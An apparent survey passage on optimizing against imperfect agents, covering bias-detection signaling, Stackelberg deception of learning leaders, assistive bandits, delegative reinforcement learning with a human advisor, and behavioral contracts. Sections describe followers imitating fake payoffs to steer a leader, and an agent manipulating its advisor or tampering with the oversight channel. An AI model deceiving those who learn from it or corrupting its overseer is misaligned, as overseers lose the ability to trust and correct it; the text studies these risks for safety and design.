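Errors can be the target of a probe too. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Detection via Signaling*, study a designer who wants to know how strongly an agent clings to its prior, the belief it held before seeing any evidence. After a message, the agent believes

w × prior + (1 − w) × the belief Bayes' rule prescribes.

An agent with w = 0 updates correctly, and one with w = 1 never changes its beliefs. The designer sees the agent's actions but not its beliefs. It knows the agent's prior and payoffs, as well as the true state of the world, and can commit to a rule for what to report.

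Suppose an investor can buy into a project that has a 20% chance of being good. She gains 1 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad, so she buys only if she thinks the chance is above 50%. The designer wants to know whether w is above or below one half. It announces that it will say "good" every time the project is good and one-sixteenth of the time when it is bad. By Bayes' rule, "good" then means an 80% chance. An investor with w = 1/2 moves halfway from 20% to 80%, which puts her at 50%, where she is indifferent. If she buys after hearing "good", her w is at most one half, and if she declines, it is at least one half.

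The message "bad" reveals nothing, because no investor would buy after it. The designer says "good" a quarter of the time, so the test takes four rounds on average, each with a new project. If the investor buys, the designer can then test whether w is above or below one quarter. In that test, "good" means a 60% chance, and the test takes three rounds on average. Chen and colleagues prove that repeating one fixed reporting rule is the fastest way to test any single threshold, and that linear programming finds the best rule quickly.

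Sometimes one message is enough. Suppose the project has a 50% chance of being good, the investor can also bet against it, and either bet gains 1 if right and loses 2 if wrong. She then needs to be at least two-thirds sure to place either bet. If the designer's message is right five times in six, an investor with w = 1/2 is indifferent to betting after both "good" and "bad", so the investor's choice after either message shows whether her w is above or below 1/2.

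No test can tell some levels of bias apart. In the first example, an investor with w above 0.625 wouldn't buy even if she were certain the project was good, so no message can separate a w of 0.7 from a w of 0.9. The test also depends on knowing her payoffs. An investor who updates perfectly would also decline a project with an 80% chance of being good if a loss mattered to her more than four times as much as a gain. The designer would mistake her caution for stubbornness, which is another case where preferences and errors can be confused. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the test becomes impossible if the agent's prior and payoffs are both unknown.

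### When the follower has to work out the leader's strategy

So far the leader has announced its mix. If it doesn't, the follower has to estimate the mix from past moves, and the leader's best strategy can change because it benefits from being understood. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* illustrates this with a self-driving car and a pedestrian who meet repeatedly. The car gets 2 if it drives on while the pedestrian waits, 0 if it stops, and −8 if it has to brake hard because the pedestrian crosses. The pedestrian gets 1 for crossing, whatever the car does. For waiting, the pedestrian gets 2 if the car stops and 0 if it doesn't, so the pedestrian waits if the car stops more than half the time.

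If the pedestrian knows the car's strategy, the car should stop just over half the time, which earns it about 1 per encounter. But suppose the pedestrian has seen the car only once and expects it to do the same again. Half the time, the pedestrian has seen the car drive on and so crosses, and the car averages −1.5. The next table gives the car's average payoff for several strategies.

| How often the car stops | After one observed encounter | Once the pedestrian knows the strategy |
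|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Always | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Stopping 90% of the time is best after one observation, although in the long run it is worth only a fifth as much as the ideal strategy. A less random strategy is easier to estimate, and it is further from the 50% border, so a small error in the pedestrian's estimate doesn't change their reply.

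The leader loses some payoff because the follower estimates its strategy imperfectly, and the paper calls this loss the inferability gap. After k observations, the gap is at most proportional to the randomness of the leader's strategy divided by √k. In one small game where the leader could ideally earn 0.5, any strategy that would earn within 0.01 of that if the follower were told it loses at least 0.01 to the follower's errors for about the first 250 encounters. In 10,000 randomly generated games with four actions per player, strategies that avoided randomness earned more on average for the first 45 encounters than strategies designed for a fully informed follower.

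The researchers also had 24 people drive a simulated car through an intersection where they repeatedly met a self-driving car, which did better when it used the more predictable strategy. Being understood matters much less when the players' interests are directly opposed, because the follower's errors help the leader. It also matters less when their interests nearly coincide, because a simple fixed action already serves both players well.

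Probing can conflict with being understood, because a leader that keeps changing its unannounced mixed strategy to learn about the follower also makes that strategy harder for the follower to estimate.

### Why an agent would hide what it is

All these methods assume that the agent isn't choosing its replies to mislead the optimizer. But an agent that looks ahead may accept a worse result now so that the optimizer treats it better later. Economists call this the ratchet effect. For example, a firm may hold back this year to avoid a tougher target next year. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) analyses the problem in a model where a planner revises a firm's incentives after seeing how it performs.

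In a simple example, a planner needs a factory to do one job in each of two rounds. The factory's cost per job is either 1 or 3, and only the factory knows which. The planner offers 2 in the first round, expecting only a low-cost factory to accept. In the second round it offers just enough to cover the cost it has inferred. A low-cost factory that accepts the first offer makes a profit of 1 in the first round and nothing in the second. If it refuses, it makes nothing in the first round but 2 in the second, because the planner infers a high cost and offers 3. It will therefore refuse unless it values later profits less than half as much as present ones.

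The planner could try to buy the information. With no discounting, it would have to offer 3 in the first round to make honesty worthwhile. With three rounds, it would have to offer 5, but a high-cost factory would accept that too and then refuse every later offer, so acceptance would no longer reveal anything. The problem is that the planner can't promise to ignore what it learns. If it could commit to offering 2 in both rounds, a low-cost factory would accept both times.

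### Imitating someone else

The follower in the two-by-two game can deceive a probing leader in the same way. If it answers truthfully, the leader finds the switching point at 50% Up and commits just below it, which leaves the follower with 0.5 per round. The follower can instead play Left whenever the probability of Up is above 1%, as if matching Up with Left were worth 99 times as much to it as matching Down with Right. The leader then concludes that it has to play Down 99% of the time and earns about 3 instead of 3.5, while the follower gets 0.99. The follower loses less than one point with each false answer and gains almost half a point in every later round.

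Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that a follower can steer the leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its security level, which is 2 in the two-by-two game. The follower does this by answering every commitment except the one that leads to that outcome with the reply that hurts the leader most. Checking whether the replies are consistent with a single set of payoffs gives the leader little protection, because the follower can always compute the best fake payoffs to imitate in polynomial time.

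The calculation requires knowing the leader's payoffs, but a follower may be able to learn those too. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), the follower reports one invented set of payoffs after another and observes the leader's optimal commitment to each. Because the leader always responds optimally, the follower can use these commitments to learn how the leader's payoffs vary, and then construct its best deception.

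A leader that expects deception can design its commitments to make it unattractive for a follower to imitate another type. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ranger who can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher who attacks one of them. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B. When the attacked area is unguarded, type A gains 3 in the first area and 1/3 in the second, while type B gains 1 in either. Both types lose 1 if caught. The ranger gains 1 by catching a poacher in the first area and 0.99 in the second, and loses 1 if the poacher gets away.

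Against a known type A, the ranger should patrol the first area 75% of the time. The poacher then expects 0 wherever he attacks. If he breaks ties in the ranger's favour, he attacks the first area and the ranger averages 0.5. Against a known type B, she should split her time evenly, which gives her 0. But if type A acts like type B, the ranger can't tell them apart. She then splits her time evenly and gets 0 from both, while type A earns 1 on average from attacking the first area.

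Her remedy is to patrol the first area very slightly more than half the time when she believes she faces type B. A real type B then attacks the second area, which lowers her payoff by only 0.005. A type A attacker must do the same to pass as type B, and he loses a third of a point on average by attacking there. He therefore does better by not pretending, and the ranger averages 0.2475, nearly the 0.25 she would get if she always knew the type. In this case, the leader protects itself by giving up the usual assumption that the follower will break ties in the leader's favour.

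Gan and colleagues show that finding the best policy of this kind is computationally hard in general. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best payoff. The problem becomes easy if the leader may randomize over commitments and considers only policies under which every type prefers honesty.

Deception doesn't always hurt the leader. In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader who knows the follower's true payoffs expects it to defect whatever the leader does, so both defect and get 1 each. If the follower convincingly pretends to like mutual cooperation slightly more than betraying a cooperator, the leader commits to cooperating almost always. The follower has to cooperate too to keep up the pretence, so both get about 3.

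### Learning slowly

A leader can also make lying unprofitable by waiting before it acts on an answer. In the two-by-two game, a best reply always earns the follower between 0.5 and 1, so deception can never gain it more than 0.5 per round. Suppose the follower values each round 10% less than the one before, and the leader waits D rounds before using a reply. All the later gains from a lie are together worth at most 5 × 0.9^D to the follower today. If the follower lies by playing Left when the leader plays Up 25% of the time, it immediately loses 0.5, so a delay of 22 rounds is enough to make it answer truthfully.

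The follower loses less by lying when the leader's mix is closer to the switching point. If the leader plays Up 49% of the time, a lie loses the follower only 0.02, and the leader would have to wait 53 rounds before reacting. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) develop this idea into a general method in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. The leader reacts slowly enough that a far-sighted follower nearly best-responds in each round, and uses a search that tolerates some wrong answers where the follower loses little by lying. This slows learning, and the delay grows steeply with the follower's patience. If the follower discounted each round by only 0.1%, the 22-round delay would grow to about 6,900 rounds.

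### Which limits keep an agent honest

An agent that cares only about the current round, or doesn't realize anyone is learning from it, has no reason to lie. A mean-based learner can't mislead the optimizer on purpose, because it chooses based on past payoffs and ignores how the optimizer will react. This short-sightedness lets the optimizer lure the learner into bad choices, but it also makes the learner's choices informative.

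Noise in an agent's choices does not guarantee that they reveal its true preferences. The Boltzmann inversion recovers those preferences only if the choices depend on the current round's payoffs alone. A poacher who plans ahead could copy another type's attacks and usual rate of mistakes, and the ranger would then get a very precise estimate of that type's payoffs instead of the poacher's own.

An agent with a small memory can still deceive. The deceptive rule "play Left whenever Up is above 1%" needs no more memory than the honest rule "play Left whenever Up is above 50%". As with the automata that blackmail their opponents, choosing the rule takes foresight, but following it takes almost none. Modest computing power is also enough for deception, because finding the best fake payoffs takes only polynomial time.

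A biased agent may also have a reason to hide its bias. An investor with w = 0.7 who hears "good" in the first test thinks the project has a 38% chance of succeeding, so she expects to lose 0.24 on average by buying. She might still buy if looking open-minded were worth more than that to her. By the correct odds, buying would earn her 0.6 on average.

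## What changes when the rational agent acts through the other?

The poacher imitates another type because the ranger will use what she learns against him. A limited agent has much less reason to mislead an optimizer that is working for it. In the assistive multi-armed bandit, Chan and colleagues pair a person who is still learning what they like with a robot that tries to get them as much of it as possible.

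### Who decides and who sees the reward

The person and the robot face a fixed set of options, each with an unknown average reward. Every round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an option, using everything they have experienced so far.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and takes either that option or a different one.
3. The person sees which option the robot took and receives the reward. The robot doesn't see the reward.

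Suppose the robot fetches someone's lunch. The person asks for soup, which has been all right so far, and the robot brings curry. If they ask for curry the next day, they probably liked it, and if they go back to soup, they probably didn't. If the robot had brought soup, it would have learned nothing about curry, because the person wouldn't have either.

If the robot takes every suggestion the person makes, it does as well as the person would alone. Doing better is harder because the robot never knows more about the rewards than the person does. Its advantage has to come from understanding how the person learns and making better use of the same experience.

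### Experts and learners

A person who already knows what they want is easy to help. Suppose there are two options whose average rewards differ by 0.5, and the person suggests the better one 90% of the time and the other by mistake. The robot simply takes whichever option the person has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the team's expected regret is then at most the sum, over all the inferior options, of

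(reward gap) / (√f* − √f)²,

where f* is how often the person suggests the best option and f is how often they suggest the inferior one. Here the limit is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 points, however long the game lasts. By contrast, any algorithm that has to learn from rewards has a regret that keeps growing in some games, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The same robot can fail badly with a person who is still learning. Suppose a familiar option always pays 0.5, and a new one pays 1 in 80% of rounds and 0 in the rest. The person starts by suggesting the new option, then always suggests the one with the best average so far. If the first try pays nothing, which happens one time in five, the person switches to suggesting the familiar option. The robot takes it, and the new option's average stays at 0 because nobody tries it again. The team then loses 0.3 per round on average,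 forever, while each repeated suggestion makes the familiar option look better to the robot.

The person would have made this mistake alone too, but a robot that knew they were learning could have prevented it by taking the new option a few more times. Chan and colleagues show that a modest amount of such exploration is enough if the person suggests the option with the best past average more often than any other option. For example, the robot could try the options in turn in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and take the person's most frequent suggestion in all other rounds. It would explore in 1% of the first 10,000 rounds and 0.1% of the first million. Because the robot keeps trying every option, the person's averages become accurate and the best option becomes their most frequent suggestion. The team is then consistent, meaning its average regret per round goes to zero.

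This robot never estimates what any option is worth. It only has to count suggestions to correct the person's failure to explore and filter out their random slips. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, Chan's results are about helping the person and don't require the robot to recover the reward function.

### A poor strategy that is easy to read

Consistency is a weak standard, because a team can meet it while learning very slowly. To learn as fast as possible, the robot needs detailed information about the rewards, and some people who learn badly on their own are very good at providing it.

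Win-stay-lose-shift is a simple rule for games in which every reward is either 1 or 0. If the last option gave 1, the person suggests it again. If it gave 0, they suggest one of the others at random. On its own, the rule performs poorly because it never settles on one option. If one option gives a reward of 1 80% of the time and the other does so 40% of the time, the person stays with the better one for five rounds on average and with the worse one for about 1.7. They therefore spend a quarter of the game on the worse option and average 0.1 less per round than if they always chose the better one, no matter how much experience they have.

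A robot that knows the rule can work out every reward from the next suggestion. Here is a short game with three options:

| Round | Person suggests | Robot takes | Reward, seen only by the person | Next suggestion, and what the robot infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0 | B, so A paid 0 |
| 2 | B | B | 1 | B, so B paid 1 |
| 3 | B | C | 0 | A, so C paid 0 |
| 4 | A | B | 1 | B, so B paid 1 |
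| 5 | B | B | 0 | C, so B paid 0 |

In round 4, the person suggests A even though A has never paid. They have only shifted away from C at random, so the robot ignores the suggestion and goes back to B. By the start of round 6, the robot knows that B has paid in two of its three rounds and that A and C have each failed once. The person has the same record but uses only the latest reward.

The robot can now choose options as if it saw the rewards itself, using any method for ordinary bandit problems. Chan and colleagues prove that the team's regret can therefore be as low as that of the best player who sees every reward. The person's suggestions don't have to make sense as choices. The person would be just as good a partner if they suggested option 1 after every reward of 1 and option 0 after every reward of 0, whatever they thought of those options.

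The result depends on the robot knowing the rule, the person following it exactly, and rewards having only two possible values. If rewards ranged from 0 to 10, the person's choice to stay or shift would show only whether the last reward was good enough to stay for.

### How much the suggestions have to reveal

Chan and colleagues use mutual information to measure how much the suggestions reveal about which option is best. If N options are equally likely to be the best, identifying the right one takes log₂ N bits, or two bits for four options. Suppose the robot takes an inferior option with probability at most f in a certain round. After seeing the suggestions up to then, it can have at most one bit of uncertainty about whether its choice is right, plus f × log₂ N bits about which option is best if its choice is wrong. The suggestions must have supplied the rest, so the mutual information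 is at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits.

With 1,024 options and a 1% chance of error, this comes to 8.9 bits. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so the team needs at least nine rewards to reach that accuracy, even if the suggestions are perfectly readable. With four options and a 10% chance of error, the minimum is 0.8 bits. With two options, the formula never gives a positive number, so it puts no limit on the robot.

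The suggestions also can't contain more information about the rewards than the person has received, so a robot that stops taking an option stops getting new information about it. Chan and colleagues conclude that a robot can't achieve the slowest possible growth in regret by taking its best guess every round. It first has to give the person enough experience of every option.

Recommender systems often get much less informative responses than win-stay-lose-shift provides. Yao, Li and Nekipelov (2021), in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, study a user who rejects recommendations that are clearly worse than others, learns from the ones they accept, and keeps the resulting rewards private. The system can still find the best option, but limiting its chance of error to δ takes a number of interactions proportional to 1/δ, and Yao and colleagues prove that no method can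 do better. If the system could see the rewards, the number would be proportional to log(1/δ). Lowering the chance of error from 1% to 0.01% therefore takes about 100 times as many interactions when the rewards are private, but only about twice as many when the system can see them.

### Simulated teams

To find the best strategy against a known learner, the robot must solve a planning problem in which it can't see the true rewards or the person's state of mind. Exact solutions are slow to compute, so Chan and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated games. They used the rewards to improve the network during training, but its only inputs were the robot's previous action and the person's latest suggestion.

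Each game had four options and lasted 50 rounds. Each option gave 1 point with its own fixed probability, which the simulator drew at random between 0 and 1. The best of four such options gives a point about 80% of the time on average, so perfect play would score about 40 points per game and random play 25.

The researchers simulated five kinds of learner. The first followed win-stay-lose-shift. The second was mostly greedy, suggesting the option with the best average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The third used Thompson sampling, which suggests each option with the probability that it is best, given the evidence so far. The fourth used the upper-credible-limit rule, a model of how people behave in bandit games, which favours options the learner is unsure about and adds some noise. The fifth used the Gittins index, a nearly optimal method.

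When the robot had trained with the right kind of learner, it lowered the regret of all four weaker learners. Win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5 with the robot's help and about 7.2 without it, while the best unassisted strategy had a regret of 3.2. In theory the assisted team could have matched the best possible play, and Chan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to imperfect training. Imperfect training also explains why the Gittins learner did slightly worse with the robot, since the robot could have avoided any loss by following every suggestion the learner made.

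The researchers then measured how much the first few suggestions from each of about a dozen strategies revealed about the best option. The more information the suggestions contained after five rounds, the lower the assisted team's regret, with a correlation of −0.82. The theory predicts this, though most of the strategies were variants of two, the mostly greedy rule and Thompson sampling, with different amounts of randomness.

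The less random variants were easier to help. When a Thompson sampler suggests a new option, the robot can't tell whether the last reward was disappointing or the sampler picked the new option by chance. Random choices can help a person explore when they are learning alone, but when a robot can do the exploring, the randomness only hides what the person has learned.

### Harm from a wrong model of the person

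Chan and colleagues also paired each robot with learners it hadn't trained for. The table below shows how many points per game the robot added to or subtracted from what the learner would have earned alone. The robot in the last column trained with an expert who knows the best option but occasionally makes random mistakes.

| Person's actual strategy | Robot trained for that strategy | Trained for mostly greedy | Trained for win-stay-lose-shift | Trained for an expert |
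|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −0.60 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | −1.19 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.28 | −1.50 |

Treating a learner as an expert hurt the mostly greedy person most. They lost nearly twice as much from it as they gained from the right kind of help. The robot took early suggestions as evidence of settled tastes, but the person was only reacting to a few lucky or unlucky rewards. In a separate test, the researchers had an observer infer the rewards from five choices. When the observer treated a mostly greedy learner as an expert, its estimate was worse than its initial guess. A robot that acts on such an estimate also affects what the person experiences next, so it can keep the person from discovering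 that they were wrong about the rewards.

A wrong model of how the person learns can also do harm. The robot trained for win-stay-lose-shift made three of the other four learners worse off, probably because it inferred too much from every change of mind. But the robot trained for mostly greedy learners helped all four of the weaker ones. A designer who doesn't know how someone learns might therefore do best with a robot that assumes little beyond people's tendency to return to what has worked.

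One result in the table is more encouraging for human users. The upper-credible-limit rule is the only one of the five that the researchers chose as a model of human behaviour, and a learner using this rule still gained 1.28 points with a robot that mistook the learner for an expert. But this is one simple model of how people play, and the same learner lost 1.19 points with the robot trained for win-stay-lose-shift.

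Even a robot with a perfect model of a person's biases may be of little help. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates a person who gives losses twice the weight of gains and overestimates small probabilities. The robot is given the exact strength of each bias. It sees what kind of outcome occurred but not what that outcome is worth to the person. It looks for values that, combined with the biases, would explain the person's past suggestions, then takes the option that looks best under those values without the biases.

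Koller and colleagues ran 300 games of 300 rounds with two options. When the riskier option was better, the biased person earned 82.0 points alone and 84.1 with the robot, while an unbiased algorithm that saw the rewards earned 100.4. The robot made up about 12% of the difference, and its effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). When the safer option was better, the person earned 161.4 alone and 159.2 with the robot, a statistically significant drop. The person's caution suited that game, and the robot removed it. They say it is unclear whether a robot could keep a bias in situations where it helps.

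### Explore, observe, exploit

In the standard version of the assistive bandit, the robot hears a suggestion every round whatever it does. Chan and colleagues also tried a version in which the robot goes first and either takes an option itself or lets the person's choice take effect. In this version, the robot has to give up control of a round to learn what the person thinks.

The trained robots learned a three-stage routine. First they took the options about equally often, which gave the person a fair sample of each. Then they let the person choose for a while and watched. For the rest of the game, they took the option the person seemed to prefer. The middle stage can be short if the person is mostly greedy. Once such a person has tried every option, a single choice has a 92.5% probability of being the option with the best average, and a second identical choice leaves little doubt.

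Robots trained with an expert skipped the first stage, since an expert has nothing to learn from it. They watched and then exploited what they saw. If the person is a learner, such a robot tries to infer the person's preferences before the person has had a chance to form them.

Win-stay-lose-shift is a worse strategy for the person in this version. The robot can still read the last reward from the person's choice, but now the team has to take the option the person picked to signal that reward. A third version, in which the two players take turns, has the same drawback. It also forces the robot to act early, when it knows little, and lets a noisy person make mistakes late, after the robot has identified the best option. In both versions, the robot still helped the mostly greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and upper-credible-limit learners, and treating them as experts worsened results in almost every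 case.

### Tests with people

These experiments used only simulated people, and each robot trained with a perfect copy of the kind of learner it was meant to help. The options also stayed the same from round to round, whereas a meal or a route can be worth more on some days than on others. Chan and colleagues name both as significant limitations.

An earlier study by an overlapping group of researchers, *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), used human players and a gentler form of control. In it, 52 people recruited online played six slot machines with an algorithm's help. Each machine paid between 0 and 4 points, and players had 30 pulls. In each round, the player named a machine, saw which one the algorithm recommended, and then made the final choice. The algorithm observed the rewards but could affect the game only through the player's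 choices.

People and UCB, a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to machines it has rarely tried, each had an average regret of 23 when playing alone. A modified version of UCB that shrinks this bonus to zero by the last pull had a regret of 22. It was the only algorithm whose advice improved people's play, and people playing with it also did better than it did alone. Teams with the modified algorithm had about 6 points less regret than teams with standard UCB, although the two algorithms differed by only 1 point alone. A third algorithm that explored very little had a regret of 36 alone, but people did about as well with its advice as with UCB's.

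How well a player does alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a team will do. Chan and colleagues found this for the simulated person being helped, and Pandya and colleagues found it for the algorithm giving the help.

People switched to the recommended machine in only about 4% of rounds, or roughly once per game. The advice seems to have worked more slowly, by changing what they chose later. Without help, people took an average of 5.4 pulls to choose a machine that the modified algorithm would have recommended, compared with fewer than 2 when they could see its recommendations. An optimizer that assumes people either follow advice at once or ignore it would therefore misjudge its influence on them.

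People also seemed to do better with an algorithm that explored the way they did. The researchers sorted the players into two groups by how they played without help. Of the 21 who tried everything first and then settled down, 57% got their best score with the modified algorithm, which plays the same way. Only 16% of the other 31 did, while 39% got their best score with the algorithm that explored very little. This evidence is weaker because the researchers formed the groups by hand after looking at the data, and the second group's average regret was about the same with either algorithm.

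In Chan's model, the person never objects when the robot overrules them. Pandya's players rejected most recommendations that differed from their own choice. A robot that overruled them and played a different machine might therefore have annoyed them or changed how they played, but neither experiment tested this.

### When one mistake can end the game

The robot can safely explore on a person's behalf in a bandit problem, because a bad option wastes only one of the team's rounds. In other environments, a single wrong move can lead to a state of irreversible harm. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls such a state a trap and points out that algorithms that explore at random eventually fall into every trap they encounter, which would be unacceptable in surgery or spacecraft control.

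Kosoy's remedy is to give the agent an advisor, such as a human operator. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor and watches what they do. The version closest to the assistive bandit is delegative inverse reinforcement learning, in which only the advisor sees the reward. Unlike the person in the bandit, this advisor already knows what is valuable and how the environment works, but they choose noisily. If an action would lose a share L of the whole game's value, the advisor chooses it at most exp(−βL) times as often as their most frequent action. The optimal action also has to be the most likely one, which *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a 2017 post by Kosoy, calls a "rather strong assumption".

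Suppose a machine has three buttons: one gives a reward of 1, one gives 0, and one ends all rewards forever. The agent doesn't know which is which. It plans about a million rounds ahead, and the advisor's β is 100,000. The advisor practically never presses the fatal button, because that would lose nearly the whole value of the game. Pressing the useless button loses only a millionth of that value, so the advisor presses it 47.5% of the time and the good button 52.5%. Alone, the advisor would earn little more than half of the available reward.

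The agent can do far better by delegating at first and counting the advisor's choices. After 3,600 rounds, the difference between the frequencies of the two choices is about three times its standard error. The agent can then press the button the advisor chose more often for the rest of the game, having delegated in less than 0.4% of the million rounds. As in the bandit, the agent learns more from the advisor's choices than the advisor itself uses.

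In the general method, the agent follows a similar rule. It plans t rounds ahead, acts alone if it expects its best action to lose less than 1/(β·t^(1/3)) of the game's value, and delegates otherwise. Over about t rounds, acting alone loses at most about t^(2/3)/β in total. Each delegation gives the agent at least a certain amount of information, so it needs to delegate only on the order of t^(2/3) times. Each delegated round loses at most about 1/β, so delegation also loses at most about t^(2/3)/β in total. If β grows faster than t^(2/3), both losses shrink to zero as the horizon gets longer. The agent then gets almost all of the available value, if the truth is among its initial hypotheses.

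### What the advisor has to be like

In the online discussion, one reader asked how the agent could be safe when a noisy advisor always has some chance of stepping into a trap. The theorem requires the advisor to become more careful as the horizon lengthens and there is more to lose. With the three buttons, the advisor's chance of pressing the fatal one is about e^(−100,000) per round. A human operator who slipped once in a million rounds would have a 0.36% chance of ending the game during the 3,600 delegated rounds. That might be tolerable, but a person doesn't slip less often just because the agent plans further ahead.

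In the example, an agent that always delegated would earn no more than the advisor, about half the available reward.

The assumption that the advisor knows enough is harder to defend. If no one can tell from observation which actions are traps, the agent's safety has to come from what the advisor already knows. An advisor with uncertain beliefs can still be useful, because the agent then does about as well as anyone could, judged by those beliefs. But the agent may create situations that the advisor doesn't understand. If it began to build a nuclear reactor and then delegated a step to an advisor who knew nothing about reactors, the advisor's choice wouldn't show what was safe. One suggestion in the discussion was that the agent could explain its plans in a diary that the advisor reads first, though the agent would then depend on the advisor understanding the explanation.

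Kosoy's later version relies less on the advisor's judgement. The agent sees the rewards itself, and the advisor only has to be "sane", which means never entering a trap and choosing an optimal action with at least some minimum probability. Seeing the rewards doesn't protect the agent from traps, because the rewards stop only after it has entered one. So it takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the advisor might take that action too, and otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

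Suppose there are two buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the other is fatal. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it delegates to the advisor, who presses the left button. A sane advisor would never do this if the left button were fatal, so the agent rejects that possibility and presses left from then on without delegating again.

In general, making the horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the limit on the agent's average loss to a tenth and increases the number of delegations about tenfold. The guarantee is much weaker when there are many hypotheses. With ten times as many, the horizon has to be roughly a million times longer to give the same limit. The proof also covers only finite lists of hypotheses, so it is far from describing an agent that starts out knowing little about the world.

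The result in Kosoy's 2017 post seems to allow for traps, which are states the agent can reach but can't leave. A commenter suspected that it applied only to environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other, because the proof discards states the agent can't reach from its starting point. That step doesn't discard traps, since the agent can reach them.

The theory also allows for corrupt states, in which the advisor stops being a reliable guide, for example because the agent has manipulated the advisor or someone has tampered with the channel between the two. The agent avoids these states by relying on an advisor who avoids them. In the original version, the advisor had to be extremely averse to corruption and behave as if the agent would do its worst as soon as corruption occurred. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* replaces this with a more general condition.

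*New paper* (2019), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Kosoy's work, acknowledges "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions" in these models. According to Kosoy's 2017 post, the most serious one for practical use is that a sane advisor can already avoid every catastrophe. The model therefore can't represent cases in which people need the agent's help to avoid causing a catastrophe or to stop one.

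## How should contracts and information be designed for an agent that makes mistakes?

A robot that picks someone's lunch controls the outcome directly, but an employer or a shop usually has to influence the other party's choice through payments and information. Economists have a standard theory of how to do this when the other party makes no mistakes. Most work on agents that do make mistakes changes one assumption of that theory at a time.

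### The standard problem

*Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) sets out the usual model. A principal offers a contract that ties pay to output, and the agent either accepts it or takes its best alternative. If the agent accepts, it chooses how much costly effort to put in. The contract can't specify that effort directly, and output also depends on luck.

The contract has to satisfy two constraints. The participation constraint requires the agent to expect at least as much from the contract as from its alternative. The incentive constraint requires the effort the principal wants to be the agent's best choice, given the pay.

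An example in *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) shows both. The amounts are scaled here so that success is worth $60 to the principal.

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% |
| Medium | $10 | 50% |
| High | $30 | 100% |

If the principal pays $20 for success, the agent's expected pay for medium effort just covers its cost, and the principal keeps $20 on average. High effort requires a payment of $40, because the extra effort costs $20 and raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. The principal again keeps $20, but the agent now earns $10 more than its alternative, a surplus economists call a rent. The principal could capture this rent by charging the agent $30 for the job and paying the full $60 for success, but in this model, as in most jobs, the agent can't pay the principal.

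An agent that dislikes risk also needs compensation for uncertain pay, so the principal wants to measure effort as accurately as possible. According to the "informativeness principle", the contract should use every signal that reveals something about the agent's effort. If the same market shocks affect several executives, for example, their firms should judge them partly against one another.

### Unusual tastes and wrong forecasts

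*Behavioral Contract Theory* (Kőszegi, 2014) reviews research in which, almost always, the principal is fully rational and the agent departs from the standard model in one specific way, such as disliking losses, favouring the present or being overconfident. Some of these agents have unusual preferences but correct forecasts. They may need an unusual contract, but they won't knowingly accept one that leaves them worse off than their alternative. An agent with wrong forecasts might accept such a contract by mistake, and Kőszegi describes a new literature on "exploitative" contracts, which firms design mainly to take advantage of these mistakes.

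Loss aversion is a departure of the first kind. A loss-averse agent compares its wage with the other wages it might have received, and a shortfall hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In Kőszegi's example, high effort makes low, medium and high output equally likely, while low effort gives low output two-thirds of the time and medium output otherwise. Suppose high effort costs the agent 1, low effort costs nothing, the alternative is worth 1, and losses count twice as much as gains. The principal could then get high effort in any of these ways:

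| Wage scheme | Gap between highest and lowest wage | Average wage |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for medium or high output | 3.0 | 2.67 |
| Three evenly spaced wages | 4.5 | 3.00 |
| Bonus for high output only | 9.0 | 4.00 |

An agent without loss aversion would cost the principal 2 under any of these schemes. Standard theory predicts three different wages for an agent that only dislikes risk, because each level of output gives different evidence about effort. The principal does best with a single bonus when the agent is loss-averse, which may help explain why bonuses are so common.

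### A gym membership for someone who won't go

Present bias can produce either kind of departure, depending on whether the agent foresees it. In 2004, DellaVigna and Malmendier worked out what fixed fee and price per use a firm should charge present-biased customers.

Suppose a present-biased gym member has ten days in a month on which she could go. Each visit costs the gym $10 and brings her health benefits worth $20 later. The effort it takes her is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $20 on a given day. When she signs up, the effort and the benefits both lie in the future, so she weighs them equally. On the day, she feels the effort in full but gives the benefits half their weight, so she goes only if the effort and the price of the visit total less than $10.

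| Member | Monthly fee | Price per visit | Visits expected | Visits made | Member's net gain | Gym's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | $25 | $10 | 5 | 5 | $0 | $25 |
| Biased and aware of it | $75 | $0 | 5 | 5 | $0 | $25 |
| Biased and unaware of it | $100 | $0 | 10 | 5 | −$25 | $50 |

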